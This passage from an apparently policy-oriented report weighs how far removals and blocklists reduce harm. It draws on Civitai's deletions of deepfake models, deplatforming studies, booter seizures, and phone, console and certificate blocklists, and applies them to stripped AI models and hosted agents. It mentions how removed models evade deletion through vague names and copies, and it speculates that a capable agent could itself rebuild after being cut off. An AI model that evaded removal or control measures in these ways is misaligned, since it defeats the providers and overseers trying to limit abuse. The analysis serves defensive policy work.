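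Displaced use may also become more or less harmful. If each displaced use does *k* times as much harm as before, the reduction in harm is *s*(1 − *dk*). Suppose users move to a site with no moderation and *k* is 1.3. Harm then falls by 44% with low displacement but rises by 10% with high displacement, even though total use has fallen.

At least a tenth of the models deleted from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, but *d* could be higher or lower than 10% because it refers to use, and archivists may have saved the most popular models first. If that tenth had accounted for 70% of downloads and half of its users found the copies, *d* would be 35%. If archivists had saved models at random and half of the users still found the copies, *d* would be nearer 5%. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these estimates.

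The value of *s* is uncertain too, because people who had already downloaded a model no longer needed Civitai. Ghosh and colleagues cite research that counted close to 15 million downloads of real-person models from the site since November 2022. The ban couldn't remove those copies, though many of them probably sat unused.

### What a better evaluation would measure

Before the removal, an evaluator should start recording weekly downloads of the affected models on every major hub and tracing copies by their contents rather than their names. The evaluator should count hosted use separately, because people who use a hosted model don't download it. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of the models they studied available through a single inference provider, which doesn't publish how often customers use them.

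New models need to be counted separately from surviving copies, because archivists can preserve an old adapter but can't supply one of a person nobody has modelled yet. A ban could leave most old models in circulation and still sharply reduce the number of new victims. Civitai's rules may have reduced new creation more than the surviving copies suggest. The company had already banned bounties for content showing real people and stopped paying creators for it, and the May ban removed the audience that had motivated them to compete on the leaderboard.

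Creation also rises and falls for other reasons. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) links a steep rise in deepfake models in August 2024 to the release of Flux, a family of image models that was better and cheaper to adapt. If a hub introduced a ban in the same month as such a release, a simple before-and-after count would make even an effective ban look like a failure.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used a method that partly solves this problem. They studied three forums where people share or request sexual deepfakes. For each, they combined other sections of the same forum into an artificial comparison, called a synthetic control:

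*Ŷₜ* = *w*₁*Y*₁*ₜ* + *w*₂*Y*₂*ₜ* + … + *wⱼYⱼₜ*.

Each *Y* on the right is one section's number of posts in week *t*. The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted combination closely followed the deepfake section before the event. The estimated effect is the gap between the deepfake section's actual number of posts and *Ŷₜ* after the event. The researchers repeated the calculation as if each of the other sections had been the affected one, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance. On one forum, the deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than its weighted combination, the most extreme of 27 results.

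In that study, activity on the three forums generally rose after the US House approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and a major deepfake site closed a week later. Both events happened between Civitai's two rule changes. Any count of deepfakes from that summer therefore reflects the combined effects of the new law, the site's closure and Civitai's ban, which no statistical method can fully separate.

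Someone applying the method to Civitai could use adapters of cartoon characters as the comparison, since the ban didn't cover them. Cartoon adapters on hubs that kept their payment services would be a better choice than Civitai's own. Card payments stopped for all of Civitai the day after the announcement, which may have discouraged people from making cartoon adapters there too.

Reappearance is easier to measure. An evaluator could draw 400 of the deleted models at random and search for copies every day. A sample of that size would estimate the share with a findable copy to within about 5 percentage points, and the daily searches would show whether copies typically return in hours or months. The evaluator could also give testers who don't know about any archive 15 minutes to find the same models. If 80% of the files survive but only 10% of the testers find one, the removal has probably stopped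 a good deal of casual use.

Harm is the most important outcome to measure and the hardest. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment with decoy image editors, only 3.6% of requests featured recognisable people. Nearly all the rest concerned ordinary people, though some of the photographs may have been AI-generated. Counting celebrity models therefore misses most of this kind of abuse. Image editors also need only a photograph, so a user who loses an adapter can switch to one, and no count of adapters would record the change. Repeating the decoy experiment on several hubs, before and after a removal, would show whether requests fall or just move elsewhere.

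### Hugging Face's removals and language models

Hugging Face's removals would make a useful second case, but little about them is public. In July 2025 the company deleted some of the models Transformer had reported and left others up, including a video model of the same actress. Transformer then quickly found many more from the same uploaders. At least in that episode, the removals depended largely on which links a journalist had sent.

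The Monet study gives a partial picture of what remained in May 2026, when the archive's entries led to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Most of these files probably don't depict real people, so the count doesn't measure how Hugging Face dealt with the 5,000 models from Civitai. Storage was concentrated enough that Hugging Face could review all 424 accounts in a few weeks, but 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so reviewers would have to examine the files.

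Deleting whole repositories would be quicker but much less precise. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, 365 of which the study had identified as harmful. Removing only one would leave every file available in the other, and removing both would also delete more than 9,600 other files, some of them presumably harmless.

In her July letter to Hugging Face, Senator Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee asked how many hosted tools the company had identified as capable of making non-consensual sexual images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. The two numbers would give an enforcement rate. To estimate the net reduction, the company would also have to report what users of the removed tools did next.

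The Civitai results apply only partly to language models. About 95% of the models in the Monet study are adapters, which are small enough to copy by the thousand. A stripped language model that fits on a laptop probably spreads in a similar way. One with trillions of weights is far harder to store and run, so *d* should be lower if the main inference providers also refuse to run it.

Displacement can also happen within one hub. When Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 in October 2026, users could switch to the same creator's other stripped version without leaving the site, so the net reduction in use was probably small. An evaluator should count use of close substitutes on the same hub as displaced use.

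API gateways could measure this better than hubs because they handle requests rather than downloads. After dropping a stripped model, a gateway could report what share of its former customers moved to another stripped model, switched to an ordinary one or stopped sending requests, without publishing anything about individuals. For models that people run themselves, public code offers a rougher measure. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub that used 216 of the image models they studied, and 10a Labs made a similar count for stripped language models. An evaluator could check each month how many such projects still point to a removed file, how many have switched to a copy and how many now use a model that refuses.

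## What bans of people, forums and apps show

Researchers have much better data on bans of people and websites, usually called deplatforming, than on removals of models. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that academics have reached no consensus on whether deplatforming works, but the studies disagree less when grouped by what the company withdrew. People who lose their account on a big social network usually lose much of their audience. A website that loses its hosting often returns within weeks, and its users may move to a similar site in the meantime.

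### Accounts on large networks

In the days after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation circulated less afterwards, including among people who had followed the removed accounts. The number of panel members sharing QAnon conspiracy theories fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. It is uncertain how much of the decline the ban caused, because the riot and the change of president happened in the same fortnight.

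Some of the content moved to other parts of Twitter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined posts about vaccines and found that such content fell steeply in the community that included Donald Trump's account (an odds ratio of 0.14, where 1 would mean no change) but rose in related right-wing communities.

Facebook's removals of hate organisations had a smaller but better-measured effect. In each of six operations, the company removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, tracked 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts, comparing audiences that had just lost an organisation with audiences that were about to lose one. People had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, as judged by Facebook's classifier, and the removals cut this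 by nearly half an item, or about 10%. These audiences also saw less hate from accounts that Facebook hadn't removed.

The organisations' keenest followers reacted by viewing and posting more hate, but this reversed within two months. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and they couldn't see what anyone did on other sites.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media*, avoided that problem by measuring interest across the web, using Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They covered 165 bans of 101 influencers, and their comparison group was influencers whom platforms banned later. After 12 months, a ban had reduced attention by 63% on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and by 43% on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). Temporary bans also reduced attention. These measures would miss a devoted fan who followed an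 influencer to a new site without searching for them, but they should capture most of the general public's interest.

### Communities that rebuilt elsewhere

When Reddit imposed sanctions on r/The_Donald and r/Incels, both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) reports that both shrank after the move, with fewer posts and newcomers. Members of the r/The_Donald community also became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation, while the r/Incels community showed no comparable change.

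Two other communities moved from Reddit to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that both their heaviest and their lightest users generally posted less there. But people who do move may stay. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, found that users of Gettr, another alternative network, were more likely to keep using it if they had been banned from Twitter than if they still had accounts on both.

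Some of the harm falls on the new site's existing users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined Voat's general-interest sections, which were not created for users displaced by Reddit's bans. The humour section became twice as toxic as its Reddit counterpart. A small model hub could face a similar problem if a large one removed thousands of stripped models, since it would have to moderate the new arrivals with far fewer staff.

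Few studies of moves after a ban can follow individuals from one site to another. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) looked at what people on Voat wrote about leaving Reddit and found that talk of migration didn't always match activity at the destination. Archivists' discussion of saving models is similarly weak evidence of how many people later use the copies.

### Parler

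Parler was a lightly moderated social network, popular with the far right, that had around 2.3 million daily users. In January 2021 Apple and Google removed it from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. It went offline on 11 January and returned with another host on 25 February.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used data from 112,705 Americans who had agreed to let a research company track their computers or phones. They picked out 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December and matched them with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites instead. The estimated effect of the shutdown is

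*δ* = Δ(Parler users) − Δ(comparison group),

where Δ is the change in the probability that someone in the group visits a given kind of site on a given day. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of the political turmoil, provided it affected both groups equally.

| Sites visited | Effect on phones | Effect on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −17.6 points | −7.4 points |
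| Other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble | +15.9 points | +10.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

These figures imply that *d*, the share of lost use that moves elsewhere, is about 0.9 on phones and 1.5 on computers. Both estimates are rough, because the margins of error are wide and someone who visited two kinds of site in a day is counted in both. Overall use may also have fallen modestly, even though the change was not significant.

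The app stores may have had more influence over Parler's rules than over its users. Apple allowed Parler back into the App Store in spring 2021, after Parler had tightened moderation in the iPhone version.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members track and harass people, many of them transgender or autistic. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who then campaigned for companies to stop serving the forum. The companies' response was probably the largest industry effort up to then to take a forum offline. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) studied that effort using the forum's complete archive of 10.1 million posts.

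Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from attacks meant to overload it, withdrew on 3 September. A Russian competitor dropped the forum two days later, and a third protection company did so on 15 September. Several of the world's largest internet carriers later refused to carry its traffic. Each time one of the forum's six addresses stopped working, visitors moved to another. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Discussion moved to Telegram during the outages and returned when they ended. A rival forum gained no measurable activity.

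By the end of 2022, the forum was stable again with roughly half its former posts, active users and traffic. This halving is a better estimate of the effect than the study's finding that 87% of casual users left. The 87% figure exaggerates the effect because it counts every casual user who had posted since 2013 and did not post again after Cloudflare withdrew, including people who had lost interest years before.

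Kiwi Farms survived largely because its owner was technically skilled and determined. Operators of such forums can keep full backups, and he later hosted the site through his own company and built his own protection against attacks. Meanwhile, daily tweets from the campaign against the site fell from nearly 900 to under 100 within a few weeks.

The forum's hardest supplier to replace was Harica, one of only two organisations issuing security certificates for dark-web sites. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates, but it postponed the decision after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had.

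### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was a leading site for sexual deepfakes. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community. It closed in May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved to other forums.

Displacement can't explain all the growth. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, far fewer than one of those forums gained. That forum's increase also began in March, before MrDeepfakes closed. On the message board 4chan, a section for requests received 3,294 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that section, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake, often of the requester's girlfriend, colleague or classmate. Demand was probably rising anyway, and the closure did too little to offset it.

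### Attack-for-hire services

Booters are websites that flood a target with internet traffic to knock it offline, typically for about $20 a month. They resemble a company selling access to a stripped model more closely than any forum does. Most of their customers lack the skill to attack anyone themselves, and large booters sell capacity to smaller ones through APIs. Unlike stripped models, booters are illegal in most countries, so police can seize their web addresses and arrest their operators.

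In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses used by booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 booter addresses under three common domain endings alone, so customers still had many others to choose from. Attacks returned to their earlier level within weeks.

A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses records of visits to the seized addresses and four separate sources of data on attacks.

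| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

The December fall may owe something to the season, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

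Most returning booters chose web addresses very similar to their old ones, but the returning sites got 80% to 90% fewer visits. Attack numbers still recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and new small ones appeared. If customers can buy the same thing elsewhere, a service can therefore lose nearly all of them without much lasting change in harm.

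Some customers didn't notice that their supplier had gone. One customer's software was still asking a seized service to launch attacks months later.

Warning potential customers has sometimes worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks elsewhere rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. A hub could show a similar warning to people searching for stripped models, but it would probably deter fewer people because using these models is usually legal.

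### Why some effects last

The effects of a ban last longest when the target's influence depends on an audience that won't make much effort to follow it elsewhere. Most people who watch a famous influencer do so because the platform shows them the videos. Parler's users, by contrast, had already chosen to join a small network, so finding another took little extra effort.

Coordination helps if companies act at the same time and cover the alternatives. Facebook removed several hundred leaders at once, which left no accounts to direct returning members to a new meeting place. Kiwi Farms lost its suppliers one by one over several weeks, so its owner could deal with each loss in turn. Parler lost its app stores and its host within days, but Gab, Rumble and Telegram stayed open. Several inference providers that refused a stripped model at the same time would achieve less if they all kept serving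 a close substitute.

Some markets have so many sellers that removing any one of them matters little. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined adverts on Telegram for servers and other services used in cybercrime, and found that the busiest seller posted only 3.43% of them. Compressed copies of stripped models come from far fewer accounts, but those accounts are easy to replace.

Stopping the operators has the most lasting effect, but it is often impossible. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) points out that many leading cybercriminals are anonymous or live where the police won't cooperate. In the first round of the booter operation, American and British police arrested seven people, and 23 of the 48 services never came back, some because their operators gave up. By the second round, most of the remaining targets had shown that they would rebuild. A hub should likewise expect its first removals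 to discourage more uploaders than later ones do.

Most people who publish stripped models have committed no crime, so arrest is rarely an option. It would also achieve less than it would against Kiwi Farms, which depended on one man's skill and backups, because everyone who has downloaded Alder-Free has a complete copy and can run it without an operator.

### How far the findings apply to models

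A banned speaker can still speak but reaches fewer people. When a hub deletes Alder-Free, people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies, and it only becomes less convenient for everyone else to get. A hosted agent is more like the banned speaker, because it can't work without a server and usually needs accounts to reach people.

| | Speaker or forum | Downloaded model | Hosted agent |
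|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to cause harm | Usually an audience | One user with a computer | A server, a model and usually accounts |
| Immediate effect of a ban | Followers have to find it again | None | It stops until its operator moves it |
| Effect of a new name | Loses part of its audience | None for people who have the file | Loses customers who can't find it |
| Change over time | New posts keep it current | The weights stay as they were | The operator can switch to a newer model |

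The 63% fall in attention to banned influencers is therefore no guide to how much removing a model would reduce its use. Also, unlike a forum, which gets duller as members leave, a model doesn't give worse answers when fewer people use it. A model doesn't become more extreme when it moves to another hub either, although its users may find more harmful models there.

The loss of casual users carries over to modified AI systems, but how much it helps depends on who causes the harm. If teenagers use an undressing app on their classmates because it is easy to find, making it harder to find should prevent a good deal of abuse. A criminal who wants a model for writing ransomware is more like the committed half of Kiwi Farms users and will probably find a copy, though the model may be too large to run at home.

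Anyone who brings back a banned service has to choose between being easy to find and being hard to remove. Booters kept recognisable names so that customers could find them, which also made them easy for police to find. The people who moved celebrity models from Civitai to Hugging Face gave them vague names, which made the models harder to remove but also harder for users to find.

Publicity from a ban is more dangerous with models than with forums. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare withdrew its services, and visits to the forum doubled the next day, but most of that interest faded within days. If a stripped model were still online somewhere and drew a similar crowd, many people could download a copy and keep it permanently.

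Suppose someone runs Alder-Free as a Telegram bot that writes scam messages for paying customers. If an inference provider cuts off the model, the operator can switch to another small stripped model in an afternoon, and the customers may never notice. If Telegram deletes the bot, the operator has to find those customers again under a new name, much as the booters did. So deleting the bot is likely to do more lasting damage than cutting off the model, unless the bot needs a model that few companies can run.

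Even so, agents may recover faster than Kiwi Farms did. Its owner spent weeks finding new suppliers, moving the site and fixing faults, and a capable agent could probably do much of that work itself.

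## What blocklists of phones, consoles and certificates show

Phones, game consoles and signed software carry identifiers that a computer can check, so in principle any service can enforce a ban on them. By contrast, a person has to recognise a banned forum that returns under a new name. Bans based on identifiers have worked best where one company runs every check, and worst where the target can move to a service that doesn't check.

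### How a stolen-phone blocklist works

Every mobile phone has an IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies its connection hardware. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, issues the first eight digits to the manufacturer, according to GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026). Six more digits distinguish individual phones, so each eight-digit code covers a million of them. The last is a check digit, calculated from the other 14 to catch typing errors. Anyone can calculate it, so it doesn't prove that a number is genuine.

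A phone sends its IMEI to the network when it connects, and the network refuses service if the number is on its blocklist. Changing the SIM card doesn't help, because the SIM identifies the customer and the IMEI identifies the phone. GSMA's *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022), a voluntary guide for operators, sets out the procedure:

1. A customer reports a lost or stolen phone. The operator confirms who the customer is and uses call records from the past 30 days to check that they used that phone. It doesn't ask for a police report.
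2. The operator blocks the phone within an hour.
3. Every hour, the operator uploads its new entries to GSMA's shared registry and downloads everyone else's.
4. Each operator checks a phone's number whenever the phone joins the network or updates its location.
5. If the owner recovers the phone, the operator that listed it removes the entry. The others unblock it within an hour of hearing from the registry.

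The block doesn't cover Wi-Fi, so a blocked phone can still work as a small tablet.

Insurers, manufacturers and resellers can also add phones to the registry, but only operators that block phones can download the list. Each entry includes a reason. If two organisations have listed the same phone, it stays on the list until both remove it. If a customer has bought a blocked phone, the operator should normally send them back to the seller for an explanation, and ask for a review only in exceptional cases. That advice is reasonable when the seller is a shop, but it is little help to someone who bought the phone from a stranger who no longer answers messages.

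### Theft in Colombia, India and the United Kingdom

Colombia has one of the strictest systems for blocking phones. Since 2011 it has kept a negative list of phones that networks must block and a positive list of phones they may serve. The positive list has to include every legal phone in the country. Privacy International's *A Tracker In Your Pocket* calls the registry bad for human rights.

The effect of Colombia's phone blocklist on theft is hard to detect. *Ensayo y error* (Castañeda, 2020), a study for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, found that operators recorded about 100,000 stolen phones a month, with no trend up or down. Officials have been more positive. The government claimed a 15% fall in March 2014, according to *Colombia to work with neighbors to limit stolen cellphone trade* (Jolly, 2014), and a Colombian presentation published by the UN's telecoms agency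 (ITU, 2021) described theft as stable and declining in the medium term.

Nobody can settle this because Colombia started without a usable baseline. Police figures go back to 2003 but cover fewer than 10% of the thefts in the registry. An industry estimate of 2.1 million thefts in 2009 would imply a large fall, but it came from a different source and may not be comparable.

Most of the phones on Colombia's blocklist were there for reasons other than theft. In 2017, stolen and lost phones made up only 23% of new entries. Networks blocked about 2.4 million phones because nobody had registered them and another 1.9 million because the regulator, the CRC, had not approved the phone model. The CRC dropped lack of approval as a ground for blocking in 2025 (CRC, 2026). A blocklist of AI models that allowed blocking for missing paperwork would probably fill up in the same way, since most models on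 the largest hub don't name the model they were derived from.

India uses its blocklist partly to find phones. When someone puts a SIM into a blocked phone, the police receive the details, including the new phone number. *Sanchar Saathi App* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the system had blocked more than 4.2 million lost or stolen phones and traced 2.6 million. A later Press Information Bureau release (2025) put the number returned to their owners at 730,000, or about 17% of those blocked. Police recovered over 77,000 more in July 2026, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July*. These figures don't show whether thefts have fallen, because recoveries can also rise when more people report their phones.

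British operators also block stolen phones, but reported thefts in London rose from 64,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. To explain the rise, the police told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that they believe about 75% of the stolen phones go abroad, most often to Algeria and to China or Hong Kong. They estimate that GSMA's registry covers only about 10% of the world's network operators, with very few in Africa, the Middle East or the Far East. Many phones also have more than one IMEI, and British networks may block only one of them.

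A thief can choose where to sell, so a stolen phone's value depends on the best market still open:

*V* = max(*p*₁ − *c*₁, *p*₂ − *c*₂, …),

where *p* is the price in each market and *c* is the cost of getting the phone there. Suppose a phone is worth nothing in Britain because every network blocks it, £400 in a country that doesn't check, and £120 broken up for parts. If posting it abroad costs £20, it is still worth £380 to the thief. Better blocking in Britain can't reduce that figure any further. The real price on London's streets is £300 to £400.

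### Copied numbers and wrongly blocked phones

Thieves can also reprogram a stolen phone with the IMEI of a legitimate one. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, cites an estimate that 5% to 8% of phones in use in Britain had been reprogrammed, although the practice had been illegal there since 2002. Farrell suggests blocking every duplicated number. GSMA recommends against this because it would also cut off the legitimate phone's owner. Under GSMA's rule, a stolen phone with a copied number will probably keep working even after the network notices the duplicate.

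As a compromise, Colombia keeps duplicated numbers on the blocklist but lets a phone work if its user can show that nobody has altered it. In a presentation to the ITU, Colombia admitted a wide margin of error in telling the genuine phone from the copy.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to fix. Once a Colombian operator reports a recovered phone, every network must unblock it within 25 minutes. Registering an unregistered phone can take up to 60 hours. In a second letter, the regulator CRC (2026) said operators may not blocklist a phone because the customer missed payments on it, and must hold evidence when they list one for fraud or loss from stock. GSMA similarly tells operators not to block phones for commercial advantage.

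Since October 2023, the London police have asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen, which would work in every country. Apple told MPs that someone might falsely claim to own a phone in order to harm its real owner, and said that over 1,000 people a month try to impersonate its customers. But the mobile operator Vodafone told the police that it sees no significant abuse of the existing blocklist. A company can also reverse a malicious block, so this objection shouldn't be given too much weight.

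### Kill switches

A kill switch locks the phone itself instead of relying on networks to block it. Apple introduced one, Activation Lock, in September 2013. After a reset, an iPhone has to contact Apple's servers and won't start without the owner's password. The lock therefore works even in countries where no network checks a blocklist.

In the following 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). The kill switch seems to have caused most of this fall. American networks had also adopted blocklists the same year, but these covered Samsung phones too, and Samsung thefts rose over the period, as WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported. Some thieves may have switched to phones without a kill switch. A Wall Street Journal review, summarised by the telecoms news site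 Commsrisk, found falls in some cities but not others.

Criminals later found ways round the lock. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that, in a sample of more than 4,000 stolen iPhones, 70% had Activation Lock on and 84% later connected to Apple's network, so at least 54% had the lock on and still connected. Some of these connections may have been failed attempts to activate a locked phone, so the figure doesn't show how many locks were bypassed.

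In June 2026, 9to5Mac reported that Apple had blocked illicit software for resetting stolen iPhones, with the help of police data. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* says phone thefts in London had fallen by 18% in a year. Apple's change probably explains only part of the fall, because the police had also made hundreds of arrests and doubled the number of officers in the West End, where thefts fell most.

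### Consoles barred for modification

Phone blocklists target theft. Console makers penalise alteration itself, which makes their bans the closest precedent for refusing service to modified AI systems.

In November 2009 Microsoft barred modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online service. Press estimates of the number barred ranged from 600,000 to a million, but Microsoft said only that it was a small percentage of the service's 20 million members. People had modified most of the consoles to play copied games, and some to run their own software. Microsoft's terms prohibited modification for either purpose, and the company didn't have to show that an owner had pirated anything.

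The ban applied to the console rather than the player's account. Owners could sign in on another machine and still play games offline on the banned one. Many soon tried to sell their banned consoles, including on auction sites. A buyer who didn't know to ask whether a console was banned could end up with one that would never go online.

Nintendo released its Switch 2 console in June 2025, and within weeks it was barring consoles that had used a cartridge designed to load copied games. A barred console can't download games or updates. The bans also affected some people who bought used consoles, who found that Nintendo had already barred their consoles because of something a previous owner did.

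One man's Switch 2 lost its online access after he played four game cartridges he had bought second-hand. An earlier owner had probably copied one of them and kept using the copy. Each genuine cartridge has its own identifier, so Nintendo can detect that two consoles are using the same identifier, but it can't tell from this alone which console has the original. Nintendo restored his access quickly, but he first had to prove that he had done nothing wrong by sending photographs of the cartridges and the seller's advert.

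These bans are hard to escape because each console contains secret keys and the maker runs the servers the console needs. No alternative to Xbox Live exists for altered consoles. The bans don't stop modification, though. People continued to alter the Xbox 360 for years, and many were happy to stay offline. Microsoft later let Xbox One owners switch their consoles into a developer mode and run their own programs, which gave hobbyists one less reason to break the console's security.

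A ban on a modified model could similarly affect someone who never modified it. A developer who picks Alder-Free from a gateway's menu is in much the same position as someone who buys a used console that a previous owner modified.

### Withdrawing trust from certificates

Software companies can withdraw trust from a program or website by revoking its certificate. A secure website presents browsers with a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. If someone steals the matching private key, they can impersonate the site, so the authority revokes the certificate before it expires.

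A browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked by downloading a list of revoked certificates, which may be large, or by querying the authority that issued it. A query slows the page down and reveals to the authority which site the person is visiting. If no answer comes, most browsers have traditionally accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would make thousands of sites unreachable whenever an authority's servers failed. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the query.

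In 2015, Yabing Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of the certificates websites were serving had been revoked, and that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked whether a certificate had been revoked. Some desktop browsers now regularly receive compressed lists of revoked certificates, which avoids a separate query for each site, but coverage still varies.

The industry also makes certificates expire sooner. A device can reject an expired certificate without receiving any message, as long as its clock is correct. The maximum lifetime of a public website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. If a thief takes a key at a random point in a certificate's life and no browser receives the revocation, the certificate remains usable for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 under the 2029 limit.

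### Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate

Revocation reaches devices much more reliably when one company controls them. Apple issues certificates that let large organisations sign iPhone apps and distribute them outside the App Store, but only to their own employees. Facebook broke this rule by using its certificate to give the public a research app that monitored their phone use, and paid people as young as 13 up to $20 a month to install it.

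Apple revoked the certificate on 30 January 2019, and the research app stopped working, along with every other app that Facebook had signed with it. These included test versions of Facebook and Instagram and the apps that staff used for company transport and lunch menus. Apple restored Facebook's access the next day. Apple also revoked Google's certificate that week over a similar app, and restored it within hours.

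Apple could act fast because iPhones won't run such apps without a valid certificate. The collateral damage happened because one certificate covered everything. If a company runs a hospital assistant and a badly behaved agent on the same API key, an inference provider that cancels the key will stop both. Giving each agent its own key avoids this and makes it easier to tell which agent did what.

### Play Integrity and GrapheneOS

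Apps can also refuse any phone without proof that it is in an approved state. Many Android apps use Google's Play Integrity service for this. When an app requests a check, Google's software gathers evidence about the phone, which on recent models includes a hardware-backed record of the system that started up. Google then returns a verdict, and the app's developer decides whether the app should continue, limit some features or refuse to run. Banks use the service to keep out phones that someone has tampered with.

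The verdict has three levels. The middle level generally requires a system that Google has certified. On newer versions of Android, the highest level also requires a security update from the past year.

GrapheneOS is a version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, modified to be harder to attack. It passes only the lowest level because Google hasn't certified it, so some banking apps won't run on it. Its developers complain that a certified phone that has missed years of security updates can pass the middle level, while their fully updated system fails. They are right that this is a poor measure of security. Google can reply that it has no way to vouch for every modified system, and that app developers choose how strict to be.

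Apps can check an Android phone's operating system without using Play Integrity. The phone can produce a hardware-signed statement that identifies the system by its developer's key, so an app can accept GrapheneOS and still reject systems it doesn't recognise. A few apps do this, but each app developer has to decide which keys to trust, and most would rather leave that to Google.

A check that accepted only an AI maker's signature would have the same fault. It would reject a hospital's version of Alder even if that version refused dangerous requests more often than the original.

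### What a working blocklist needs

A blocklist works well if its targets can't easily change their identifier, every service they might use checks it, and someone can correct mistakes quickly. Phones and consoles meet these conditions to different degrees, but downloaded models meet almost none of them.

| Target | Identifier | Who checks it | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | IMEI, which some people can reprogram | Networks that take part | Within hours, if the operator that listed it agrees |
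| Console | Secret keys in the hardware | The maker, whenever it goes online | Up to the maker, which may want proof |
| Website certificate | A signature that is practically impossible to forge | Browsers, often unreliably | The site gets a new certificate |
| Downloaded model | None that survives alteration | Nobody, once it is on a private computer | A hub can restore the page |
| Hosted agent | Its account and access keys | Each service it uses | The service reactivates the key |

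A phone network can look up a phone's ID number in a blocklist, but recognising altered copies of Alder-Free takes tests that give only probabilities. A model's maker also can't build in a reliable kill switch, because anyone with the weights can run them with software that ignores it.

A hosted agent is easier to identify because it depends on access keys and accounts. The provider keeps its own record of each key, so the operator can't alter one the way a thief can change a phone's identifying number. Keys can also expire after an hour unless the provider renews them, so a revoked key soon stops working even at a service that missed the revocation notice.

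The operator can still open a new account. Suppose an agent earns *g* dollars a day, the provider takes *t* days to detect it, and a replacement account costs *r*. Starting again is profitable whenever *gt* > *r*. A scam agent that earns $50 a day and lasts ten days makes $500, so a $5 account won't deter its operator. A provider could raise *r* by asking for verified identity or a deposit, or reduce *t* by monitoring more closely. Identity checks are reasonable for customers who want to run thousands of agents, though they would be excessive for small accounts.

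Gaps in a blocklist's coverage are a bigger problem for models than for phones. Sending a stolen phone to Algeria takes a courier and several days, while a small model can be moved to another hub in minutes at almost no cost. One hub that doesn't check the blocklist is enough to keep the model available. The largest models are closer to consoles, because only a few companies can run them at a useful speed.

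Companies' incentives also differ. A phone operator that blocks a stolen phone helps its own customer, whereas an inference provider that refuses a stripped model turns away a paying customer. A shared registry of revoked agents could copy GSMA's rule that only operators that block phones may download the list. If the registry also helped providers avoid fraud, this rule would give them some reason to take part, but it wouldn't persuade a provider that makes its money from stripped models.

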